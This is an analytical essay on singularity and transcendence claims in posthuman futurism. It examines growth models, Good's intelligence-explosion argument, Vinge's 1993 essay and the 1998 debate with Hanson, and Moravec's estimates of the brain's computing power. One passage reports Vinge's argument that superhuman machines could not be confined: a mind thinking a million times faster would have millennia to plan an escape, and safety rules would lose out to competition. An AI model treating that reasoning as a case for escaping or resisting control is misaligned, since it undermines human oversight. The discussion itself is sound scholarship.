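# Exponential growth of intelligence and the idea of transcendence in posthuman futurism

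## What the claim is and where it came from

Posthuman futurism is speculative writing about a time when beings far more capable than present humans exist, whether machines, altered people or some mixture of the two. These writers use "posthuman" for both such a being and the era it lives in. Their central claim is that once the capability of machines passes a threshold, it grows so fast that machines surpass humans, merge with them or replace them. The best-known versions of the claim come from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Moravec and Kurzweil both used a form of the word "transcend" in their books' subtitles.

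The claim joins three steps, each of which needs its own support:

1. The capability of machines grows exponentially, by a constant percentage in each unit of time.
2. Past some threshold the growth feeds itself, because capable machines help to build more capable ones.
3. The result carries intelligence beyond the human condition.

A person can accept any one of these steps and doubt the others. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, gives a simple case of the third step without the first. He holds human intelligence constant and lets machine intelligence rise by the same amount every year, so it eventually passes the human level without accelerating. The second step doesn't guarantee the third either. The feedback loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses that term both for loops that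 explode and for loops whose gains soon fizzle out.

The phrase "technological singularity" tends to blur these differences. Vinge used it for the point after which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to humans, but Sandberg counted nine meanings in use, among them accelerating change, runaway self-improvement and humanity being succeeded by something else. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, treats the theory as fundamentally a claim about the future growth rate of machine intelligence. That description fits the first two steps well, but the third is a claim about what the growth would amount to, which a growth rate alone cannot establish.

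### Three growth rules

Types of growth differ in their percentage growth rate, which is the growth in a period divided by the size at the start of it. If the rate stays the same, the growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes. If the rate keeps rising past every fixed level, the growth is super-exponential and eventually overtakes every exponential. In logistic growth, which follows an S-curve, the rate falls as the quantity nears a ceiling. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, states that logistic growth is proportional both to what the process has already achieved and to what remains. Growth is therefore slow at the start, fastest in the middle and slow again near the top.

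The table applies one rule of each kind to a starting value of 1. The numbers are plain arithmetic and measure nothing real.

| Period | Exponential: grows 100% every period | Super-exponential: grows 100% in the first period, then 10 percentage points more each time | Logistic: grows 100% times the unfilled share of a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
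| 6 | 64 | 127.5 | 47.4 |
| 8 | 256 | 895 | 92.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7,268 | 100.0 |

After two periods the columns are so close that a measurement error of ten per cent would hide the difference. After ten, the super-exponential value is about seven times the exponential one, and the logistic value has almost stopped growing. Ord describes the logistic curve as an exponential minus a second term, representing something like overcrowding, which starts very small and eventually dominates. Someone who sees only the early part of the curve may be unable to tell that the second term exists.

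The values in the super-exponential column stay finite however far one extends it. Some faster growth rules reach infinity at a definite date, called a finite-time singularity. The differential equations show which rule follows from which assumptions. This infinity is a property of the formula, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the real quantity to become infinite.

### Why an exponential has no threshold

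Popular accounts often mark a point on an exponential curve where slow growth turns explosive. Kurzweil calls this point the "knee of the curve" in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), an exchange with the transhumanist philosopher Max More.

The apparent knee in an exponential curve depends on how the graph is drawn. If the exponential column of the table is plotted for ten periods, with 1,024 at the top of the page, the line stays near the bottom for most of the way and seems to lift off around period 7, when it has reached 128, an eighth of the height. If it is plotted for twenty periods, the top of the page is 1,048,576, the value at period 7 is about a hundredth of one per cent of that, and the line seems to lift off around period 17. The bend appears about three doublings before the right-hand edge, wherever the graph ends. Modis points out that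 stretching or shrinking the vertical scale also moves the knee. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the page multiplies the value by the same factor, the exponential is a straight line with no bend.

A chart of exponential growth that ends today will tend to show the bend close to today, which is awkward for forecasters. Kevin Kelly complained on his blog, The Technium, that an exponential always seems about to rise to infinity "just about now".

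In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil argued that a computer network growing from 10 million nodes to 20, 40 and then 80 million follows the same curve as it did when it was tiny, but the later doublings change the world far more. This is a fair reply, and it moves the threshold from the curve to the effects of growth. Similarly, water rising at a steady rate overtops a levee at an hour that depends on the levee's height, and the rate doesn't change when it does. On this reading, someone who claims that exponential growth will reach a turning point has to show what happens at a given level of capability, which can't be read from the curve.

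Even so, the second step requires a change in the growth itself past a certain point, not only in its consequences. Growth at a constant percentage rate cannot produce such a change, so something in the cause of the growth must differ before and after that point. Machines taking over the design of machines would be a change of that kind, although whether and by how much this would speed up growth is a separate question.

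### Von Neumann's two thresholds

The mathematician John von Neumann gave an early account of such a change in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, printed in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. He asked whether a machine can build another machine as complicated as itself. Experience with machine tools suggests that it cannot, because the builder has to contain a full description of the product as well as rules for assembling it, so each generation should be simpler than the last. But complicated organisms descend from simple ones, which suggests the opposite.

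Von Neumann resolved the conflict by sketching a machine with three components: one that builds whatever a coded description specifies, one that copies descriptions, and a controller that runs the other two in turn. Given a description of itself, the machine builds a second machine and adds a copy of the description to it. Later generations can inherit an accidental change in the description, much as they would a mutation. He concluded that below a critical size machines can build only simpler machines, but that above it the process "can become explosive", with each machine able to make others more complex than itself. He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of elementary parts.

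Below the critical size, each machine in a chain builds a less complicated one, and above it, machines can build more complicated ones. Von Neumann hedged this claim heavily, saying that nobody yet knew how to define or measure "complication". He was discussing construction and made no claim about thought. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, Muehlhauser (2012) judges that von Neumann came very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion, which seems about right.

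Futurists more often cite a different remark of von Neumann's, which they know second-hand. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir for the American Mathematical Society, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in human life. Ulam wrote that these gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. This is one sentence of paraphrase in a long obituary, and it mentions neither machine intelligence nor a date. In the passage reprinted in *What is the Singularity?*, Vinge himself observed that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not superhuman intellect.

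In mathematics, a function near an essential singularity approaches no limit, finite or infinite. If Ulam meant the term strictly, he was describing a breakdown in regular behaviour, not a curve shooting upward. He may not have meant it strictly. In a letter to Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) said he had written the first draft of the memoir in haste to meet a deadline.

### Good's argument, step by step

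Ulam's sentence includes acceleration and an end to human affairs as we know them, but no mechanism connecting the two. The British statistician I. J. Good supplied one. Others before him had expected machines to surpass humans. According to Muehlhauser's timeline, Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that humans were creating their own successors, and Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip us. Good described an "explosion" of machine design in 1959, but later writers quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1965). That paper grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, according to its author's note, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces along with the key passage.

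Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can. Good concludes that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Some later quotations, including Sandberg's, leave out that condition.

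Good's reasoning is nearly conclusive up to the claim that the machine could design better machines, because that claim follows almost directly from the definition. But the argument starts from a machine that already surpasses every human at everything intellectual, and it doesn't explain how anyone would build one. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of quotations from him, but no one did.

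The weakest step in Good's argument is the claim that an "explosion" would follow. As Ord points out, Good implicitly assumes that the design process can repeat, with the first machine creating a second, the second a third, and so on. But repetition alone is not enough. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is better by one unit, that successor designs one better by half a unit, the next gain is a quarter, and so on. Every machine is better than its maker, as Good says, yet the total gain never reaches two units. An explosion requires a further assumption, which Good's passage doesn't include, about the size of the successive gains or the time each repetition takes, which Ord calls the generation time.

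It contains no exponential either. Good reaches the second and third steps of the claim without any data on past growth. Later writers connected his feedback loop to a measured trend in technology, and readers can easily assume that he made the connection himself.

### Two meanings of "posthuman"

Transcendence in the futurist sense is a forecast about abilities. In his exchange with Kurzweil, More describes a historically brief transition from the human condition to a posthuman one, in which people are ageless and superintelligent and deliberately reshape their bodies and minds. His forecast doesn't require infinite growth or a single date. People could be at different stages at the same time, and he thought it fairly likely that very long lives would come before superintelligence. He contrasts this "surge" with a version he associates with Moravec, in which machines overtake humans, who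 have no guaranteed place unless the machines choose to enhance them by uploading, which means copying a mind's working pattern from a brain to a computer. These writers use "transcendence" for any such route past human biological limits, whether through successors, merger with machines, or uploading.

Academic posthumanism has little in common with posthuman futurism beyond the word "posthuman". Scholars in the humanities such as N. Katherine Hayles and Rosi Braidotti criticise an inherited idea of "the human" as a self-contained rational individual who stands apart from animals, tools and surroundings. They use "posthuman" for a different account of what people already are, which doesn't depend on superintelligence or exponential growth. The two views can even conflict, because a futurist who hopes to move a mind out of its body intact relies on an idea of the self that an academic posthumanist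 is likely to reject.

### What a transcendence curve plots

"Transcendence curve" is best used as a label for a family of graphs. Typically, a line for machine capability starts far below a flat line for human capability, crosses it and keeps rising. The rising line may be straight, as in Sandberg's example, or exponential, or steeper.

It does not specify what the vertical axis measures either, which matters more than the shape of the curve. The formulas that Kurzweil showed More track calculations per second per unit of cost. Several recent economic models use the computational efficiency of AI systems, which avoids the difficult problem of measuring intelligence but, as Ord says, makes them models of an efficiency explosion. A line for machines can cross a line for humans on a graph only if both use the same unit. One can at least try to estimate the human brain's calculations per second,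 but it is far from clear what unit would measure intelligence in Good's sense, which covers all intellectual activities together.

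## Vinge's argument from greater-than-human intelligence

Vernor Vinge's version of the claim depends on an event, the creation of minds more intelligent than any human. He used the measured improvement of computer hardware only to estimate when that event would come. He relied on an analogy with evolution to predict what would happen afterwards, so his argument doesn't need a common unit for measuring machine and human intelligence.

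Vinge first described the idea in print as a problem for science-fiction writers. In a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, he argued, and writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls this piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He returned to the idea in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). The guest editor who later printed Vinge's *Technological Singularity* in *Whole Earth Review* first encountered the idea in that novel.

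### The premises of the 1993 essay

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, gave the argument its full form, first at a NASA symposium and then in the magazine. It has five premises:

1. Technology can produce greater-than-human intelligence, and can do so in several ways.
2. Hardware is improving so steadily that this will probably happen between 2005 and 2030.
3. Such minds will speed up progress and will create still more intelligent minds in still less time.
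4. Nobody can prevent this, because every advance in automation gives its owner a competitive advantage.
5. The world that follows will be too different for present humans to foresee.

Vinge names four routes to the first greater-than-human intelligence. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large network might wake up together with its users. People and computers might become so closely linked that together they count as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect. Vinge takes the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, but by his own account all except the biological one depend on better hardware, which weakens that reason because those three could fail together.

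Vinge called the linking of people and computers Intelligence Amplification. He thought it was very likely much easier than building an artificial mind from scratch, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. If he was right, a combination with superhuman test performance existed in 1993. No runaway growth in intelligence followed, so his threshold for it must be well above beating people at tests.

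The dates depend on how much computing a brain does. Vinge thought it probably foolish to expect human-level intelligence from hardware less powerful than a brain. He also expected programmers to make many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. At an August 1992 workshop he describes, most participants accepted Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion.

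If hardware doubles every eighteen months, a thousandfold gap closes in about 15 years and a ten-billionfold gap in about 50. The larger gap would close around 2042, well after the end of Vinge's window. The hardware trend therefore gives a date only if the brain's computing power is already known. Vinge acknowledged this and wrote that if the pessimists were right, "we might never see a Singularity".

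Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years.

### Thought and natural selection

Vinge's case for a runaway rests on a comparison with the evolutionary past. Natural selection tests a variation by letting animals live or die, so the world serves as its own simulator and each test takes lifetimes. Humans can run the test in their heads, for example by picturing a raft sinking and rejecting the design before anyone sails on it. Vinge said this lets us solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, and he expected computers to run such simulations much faster still.

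The comparison is good evidence that a new way of testing ideas can enormously increase the pace of change. It is weaker evidence that the pace would keep increasing, because each change in the story is a jump from one speed to another. Humans came to change things faster than natural selection does, but they did not then repeatedly redesign their own brains. To argue for runaway growth, Vinge adds that the new minds would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". Good's argument lacked this assumption about generation time. Vinge states it, but supports it only by saying that he sees no reason why it should be false.

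Vinge called the result an "exponential runaway", but growth is faster than exponential if every generation brings the same percentage gain and the time between generations shrinks towards zero.

### Why he thought nobody could prevent it

Vinge argued that if the Singularity can happen, it will. He thought the economic, military and artistic advantages of automation were so great that, even if every government feared the Singularity, a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first.

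Vinge also rejected a proposal by Eric Drexler, known for his writing on nanotechnology, that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One of their days would give the prisoner more than 2,700 years to plan an escape. He thought building rules into the machine would also fail, because rules strict enough to work would make it less able than unrestricted machines, and competition would favour the unrestricted ones.

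The argument from competition explains why each party would want to continue while the others do, but it doesn't rule out an agreement to stop and check on one another. Vinge's essay doesn't examine how such an agreement might work. In late 2026 the economist Noah Smith applied the argument to current proposals to slow AI development on his blog, Noahpinion. He was slightly more optimistic than Vinge. He thought people who were frightened enough could arrange a slowdown, though not a complete halt. By his rough figures, halving the rate of progress might delay an intelligence explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037.

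### Runaway and unpredictability are separate claims

Vinge uses "singularity" to mean both runaway progress and a limit on human foresight, but either could occur without the other. Machines might improve themselves within days while pursuing aims that people understand, or minds that nobody can understand might develop over centuries.

Vinge's distinction between weak and strong superhumanity shows how much his claims differ. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-like mind running very fast, while a strongly superhuman mind differs from ours in kind, as a human's differs from a dog's. Vinge doubted that a thousand years of speeded-up dog life would produce any human insight. His evolutionary comparison relies on speed, which leads most directly to weak superhumanity. The limit on foresight requires strong superhumanity, which he supported with analogies to animals and some conjectures about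 what such minds would be like.

Vinge conjectured that superhuman minds would communicate at far higher rates than speech allows, and could copy and merge parts of themselves. He argued that a human who joined them could not live forever with a mind of fixed capacity, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop. The mind would have to grow, and once it had grown enough, it might have little fellow-feeling with the person it used to be. Vinge wrote that Intelligence Amplification would allow people to take part in "a kind of transcendence", but he was not sure that much of the original person would survive it.

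Vinge described the limit on foresight more strictly at some times than at others. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, excerpted in an Elon University collection of predictions, he said that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the point where machines become smarter than any human. In 1998 he explained the term "singularity" more modestly, as a metaphor from mathematics and physics for a place where a simple, smooth model fails and a more complicated description is needed. He denied that anything would become infinite. He also liked "the transcendence" as an alternative name because it avoids the suggestion of infinity, though he noted its religious associations. The SF Encyclopedia also links the singularity to transcendence, describing the usual outcome in fiction as "Transcendence stripped of mysticism".

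In his 1992 novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge depicted transcendence as a region of space. The novel's galaxy has zones where physical conditions limit how intelligent minds and machines can be. In the Slow Zone, technical progress levels off after a few hundred years. Civilisations in the Beyond have better technology, and godlike beings called Powers live in the outermost region, the Transcend. These zones let Vinge write about recognisable people in a far future, which his own argument would otherwise have prevented. The novel shows that he could imagine intelligence reaching a limit, though it is not evidence for his forecast.

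### The 1998 exchange

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to test the idea. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed from 6 to 20 September 1998 on the Extropians email list, a forum for transhumanists.

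Vinge had often compared humans facing posthumans to animals facing humans. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) disputed the conclusions drawn from such comparisons. Hal Finney, a programmer, pointed out that insects manage rather well among people. A butterfly behaves as if it had a simple model of the world in which large animals are threats to avoid, and this model works for humans. Lice, ants and cockroaches thrive around people without understanding anything about human thought. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour without coming close to understanding posthuman minds.

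The example supports the possibility of limited foresight. A butterfly's rule works on humans because they share a property, size, with the animals that shaped the rule. People could likewise expect to predict whatever posthumans have in common with things already known, such as a need for energy. But a butterfly cannot foresee an insecticide, and the events that matter most to humans might be just as unforeseeable to them.

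Hanson argued that creatures with a human level of cognition could understand higher levels at least in general terms, if slowly. He also complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that stopped capable people from thinking about the subject. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" in reply. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On this view, a superhuman being might have a conscious part no deeper than a human's, sitting on top of vast unconscious processing, so that it would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge fell back on the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that progress would then become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past.

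This was a real concession, and Hanson accepted the weaker wording. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, then moved the dispute to timing. Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would grant that humanity's descendants might become very hard to imagine over a billion years, whereas Vinge expected something comparable within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson took the evolutionary comparison to mean that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors involved, and he saw two problems with that:

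- Progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years, until a century ago, with no change in the speed of brains.
- Computers had become far faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress.

Finney answered that computers might still have been too small a share of the world's total thinking power to make a difference, and that there could be a threshold. Hanson replied that even if total computing power was what counted and computing came to dominate the economy, growth might settle at one doubling every two years. That is about 41 per cent a year, which would be extraordinarily fast for an economy but far slower than a transformation in days.

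Hanson thought the most coherent argument for explosive growth came from another participant, Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Yudkowsky's example, computers as capable as human researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The faster machines make the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, when the formula gives an infinite speed. Hanson objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the doubling time of computer hardware, and that nobody would expect twice as many researchers to halve that time. Yudkowsky said he had meant the example to illustrate positive feedback, not to serve as a technical argument.

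Vinge declined to defend a particular speed. Hanson gave up, writing that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come with superhumans, and that his dramatic opinions about pace were not part of the concept. That seems largely fair to the two points Vinge defended in 1998, neither of which mentions a runaway, but it is less fair to his 1993 essay, where he calls the runaway the essence of the Singularity.

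Another participant, Michael Lorrey, proposed replacing the singularity with a horizon, which recedes as people advance, so nobody ever reaches it. Vinge agreed that someone who became more than human would see it that way. He kept the term "singularity" because a horizon implies that the same traveller moves on, and he doubted that personal identity would survive so large a change. He wrote that a child encompasses the embryo it came from, but nobody would describe that development as an embryo seeing a little further.

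### Soft and hard takeoff

In the same discussion Vinge sorted the possibilities into no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005) defines a soft takeoff as a transition that takes years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes a very short time, perhaps less than 100 hours, with no obvious warning. Vinge placed Moravec and Ray Kurzweil among those who expect a soft takeoff.

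Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff. A hard one would resemble an avalanche or an earthquake more than a social change, and might come as the climax of an arms race or as a side effect of an innocent experiment. The Long Now Foundation (2007) reports that he answered "About four hours" when someone at a question session asked how long machines might be clever enough to exterminate people without yet being wise enough to keep them.

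In September 1998 Vinge ranked the possible outcomes by likelihood, though he called it foolish to bet. He put a very hard takeoff from large numbers of small networked processors first. His second most likely outcome was that people would never learn to manage complex software, so no singularity would occur. Gentler routes through Intelligence Amplification and a gradual merging of society with its machines tied for third. By 2005 he was calling the Singularity "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely non-catastrophic scenario.

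### Signs of failure, and what can be checked by December 2026

In his 1993 essay, Vinge said that if he was wrong, he would expect hardware performance curves to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design work needed for further improvements. The result would be some very powerful machines in which nothing ever "wakes up". This would be a golden age, but also an end of progress.

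Vinge's later accounts put more weight on software. He half-jokingly proposed a "Murphy's Counterpoint" to Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every couple of years. It holds that the best possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount to software's best possible effectiveness, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in software. Vinge called his wording a bungle because he hadn't said how to measure effectiveness. Even linear growth could eventually pass the human level.

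Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, called a future without the Singularity the Age of Failed Dreams. Its symptoms include software projects that fail more and more spectacularly as they try to exploit better hardware, and disasters in fully automated systems. Signs that the Singularity was coming would include lasting technological unemployment, rather than jobs moving between sectors, and the replacement of conventional software engineering by less predictable, more biological methods.

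Some of Vinge's predictions can be checked as of December 2026. As he expected, no superhuman intelligence appeared before 2005. The evidence from hardware is mixed. Single processors stopped getting much faster in the mid-2000s, mainly because they ran too hot, but manufacturers kept raising total performance by running many processors in parallel. This slowdown differed in both cause and extent from the levelling Vinge described. Developers now train the leading AI systems on data instead of specifying their behaviour line by line, which is close to the biological approach he was watching for. He suggested in 1998 that this approach might prevail within ten or fifteen years, but it took longer.

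Vinge's main forecast remains unresolved. In *The Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. That period ended in March 2023, but the prediction is hard to test because the means could exist before anyone uses them. His window for the actual creation of superhuman intelligence has four years left. AI systems already outperform people at many tasks, and Smith expects them to become superhuman in most domains within a fairly small number of years, which implies that they aren't yet.

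People disagree about whether AI is now speeding up its own development in the way a runaway requires. The claim about prevention hasn't been fully tested, because nobody has imposed a worldwide ban. Nobody can check whether strongly superhuman minds would be incomprehensible until some exist. Even 2030 is a less decisive date than it looks, because Vinge allows for a soft takeoff, and people could disagree for years about whether the transition had begun. For example, by Smith's account, AI went in three years from failing at addition to solving problems too hard for human mathematicians, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion.

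## Moravec's argument from computing power

Vinge needed an estimate of the brain's computing power to predict when superhuman machines would arrive, and most people at his 1992 workshop accepted Hans Moravec's. Moravec programmed mobile robots, first at Stanford and later at Carnegie Mellon University, and became interested in the subject because his computers were far too slow to process the images from a robot's camera. He estimated how much computing a brain does, then extrapolated the falling price of computing to estimate when a cheap machine could do as much. He expected machines with human abilities to follow soon afterwards and eventually to become humanity's descendants.

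Moravec measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is a basic step, such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the result in memory.

### From the retina to the brain

Nobody can count the brain's computations directly, so Moravec began with a piece of nervous tissue whose job programmers had already learned to imitate. The retina, a thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, picks out edges and movement before any signal travels deeper into the brain. About a million nerve fibres leave it, one for each small patch of the image. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, scaled this up to the whole brain:

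- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a million detections take 100 million instructions.
- The retina makes those million detections about ten times a second, which comes to a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.
- Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

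The last factor is rough. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec compared weights instead of volumes. The brain weighs 1,500 grams and the retina's processing circuitry 0.02 grams, a ratio of 75,000, and he rounded the resulting estimate up to the same 100 million MIPS. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he called the figure a "risky extrapolation" that would have to do until someone found a better one.

Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match what the brain does, not to simulate its cells. His figure of 10^14 instructions a second allows 1,000 for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He had in mind efficient programs that do the job of a thousand neurons together without copying any of them. *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) records an exchange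 with readers who included Robin Hanson, Anders Sandberg and Paul Hughes. Hughes suggested that structures inside each neuron might also compute, which would raise the requirement at least a hundredfold. Moravec's approach gave him a good answer, which was that he had measured the output of the whole retina and so had already counted whatever contributes to it.

It is harder to show that the retina is typical of the brain. Sandberg pointed out that the retina is flat, regular and highly optimised, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more. He also thought Moravec should have compared numbers of neurons, and concluded that Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS might be ten or a hundred times too low. But by Sandberg's own figures the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so counting neurons lowers the estimate, to between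 1 million and 10 million MIPS, rather than raising it. His separate calculation, based on signals passing between columns of cells in the cortex, did give a higher figure of 10 billion MIPS.

Moravec defended his use of volume on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons use about as much of an animal's resources as one neuron twice the size, so he expected evolution to maximize computing per unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells. He accepted that relying on the retina could make his estimate too high or too low. The retina might do an unusually large amount of computing for its volume because vision matters so much, or an unusually small amount because it has to be transparent.

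Moravec used chess to support his estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program spends about 16,000 instructions on each position, so matching Deep Blue's speed would take about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took the closeness of the match as evidence for his figure. But nobody has measured that fraction. If it were a three-thousandth, the same reasoning would put the brain at about 10 billion MIPS, so the chess result is compatible with almost any estimate.

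Matching the brain would also require enough memory. Moravec assumed that the brain stores about one byte at each of its 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, or 100 million megabytes in total. That is one megabyte for every MIPS of the brain's estimated speed, about the same ratio that computer buyers had settled on over the decades.

### How the estimate and the date moved

Moravec made two lower estimates before reaching 10^14. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled how his thinking had changed since the early 1970s. The table combines his account with what he published at the time.

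| Period | Operations a second | Method | Price of the machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–76 | 10^12 | Counting switching operations in the brain | $1 million, or a few billion as he recalled in 2004 | Mid-1980s |
| 1988, *Mind Children* | 10^13 | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | $10 million; later $1,000 | Before 2010; by 2030 |
| 1998, *Robot* | 10^14 | Retina, scaled up by volume | $1,000 | 2020s |

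Moravec made his earliest and boldest forecast in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976). He estimated that the brain had a million times the power of the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, which ran at about 1 MIPS. He thought $1,000 could already buy a machine not much weaker than a PDP-10, so $1 million would buy a thousand of them. The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years, but he expected cheap processors to bring a hundredfold fall in the next five years and a tenfold fall in the five after that. By 1986, $1 million would then buy the equivalent of a million machines, compared with 100,000 at the historical rate.

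Much of the delay in Moravec's later forecasts comes from waiting for computing power to become cheaper. By the end of the 1970s he could see that nobody would fund an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, and by the mid-1980s he doubted that anyone would devote even one supercomputer to AI. In 1998 he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available more cheaply. He decided that human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

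Moravec's forecast for cheap machines hardly changed between the two books, even though he had raised the requirement tenfold, because the price of computing had fallen faster than he expected. In his 1998 paper he gave the date as the 2020s, and once as "before 2030". In 2004 he remembered it as about 2030. He was less consistent about the pace. In *Rise of the Robots* he said that personal computers were a million times too weak and that "at the present pace" the gap would take 30 or 40 years to close. A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings, which would take about twenty years if computing power at a given price doubled every year, as he had just reported. Thirty or forty years fits the slower doubling times he reported for earlier decades.

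The *Mind Children* forecast for a supercomputer came true early and at a lower price than predicted. By Moravec's account, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers in 2004 for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations a second. But by then Moravec thought a brain needed ten times as much computing power, and researchers were not using such machines for robotics.

### Hardware first or ideas first

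A forecast of when hardware will be powerful enough predicts when intelligent machines will arrive only if hardware is the limiting factor. Moravec held that AI programs improve about as fast as the computers their developers can afford, and he used this to explain the field's slow start. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, yet the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS in 1990. According to Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, AI groups used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s but $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s, so shrinking budgets had cancelled out the benefit of falling computer prices.

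When budgets stopped falling around 1990, the power available to each program began to double every year. Programs soon read printed text, recognised speech and steered vehicles. In 1995 the experimental car Navlab V crossed the United States, driving itself more than 95 per cent of the time with a 25-MIPS laptop. The timing fits Moravec's explanation well, but researchers also improved their methods in those years, and he didn't separate the two causes.

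John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, thought the field lacked ideas and used to joke that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He thought the computers of the day could reach it if someone programmed them well enough, but he allowed that the shortest path might include the millionfold increase that Moravec wanted.

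McCarthy also proposed a test of Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known and that computers were merely too slow to run them. He calculated from Moravec's own figures that a PDP-10 should be able to process one picture fully in 160,000 seconds, or about two days. McCarthy argued that Moravec could therefore demonstrate the brute-force solution if it existed, since he had already used several times that much computer time.

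This is a strong reply to the claim that only speed was missing, but a weaker one to another argument in Moravec's essay, that faster machines help people find the ideas. He compared AI with early aviation, in which engineers learned to refine wings after they had engines powerful enough to get poor designs off the ground. Likewise, a researcher who waits two days for each picture can try very few designs.

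In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), McCarthy still believed that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough. He thought chess programs had substituted computation for understanding, and that when a machine needs enormous computation to match a person, its designers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. Since most researchers believed that AI needed fundamental new ideas, he concluded that nobody could predict when human-level machines would arrive. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec granted that the claim that computers were already fast enough could seem plausible for reasoning, but called it "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

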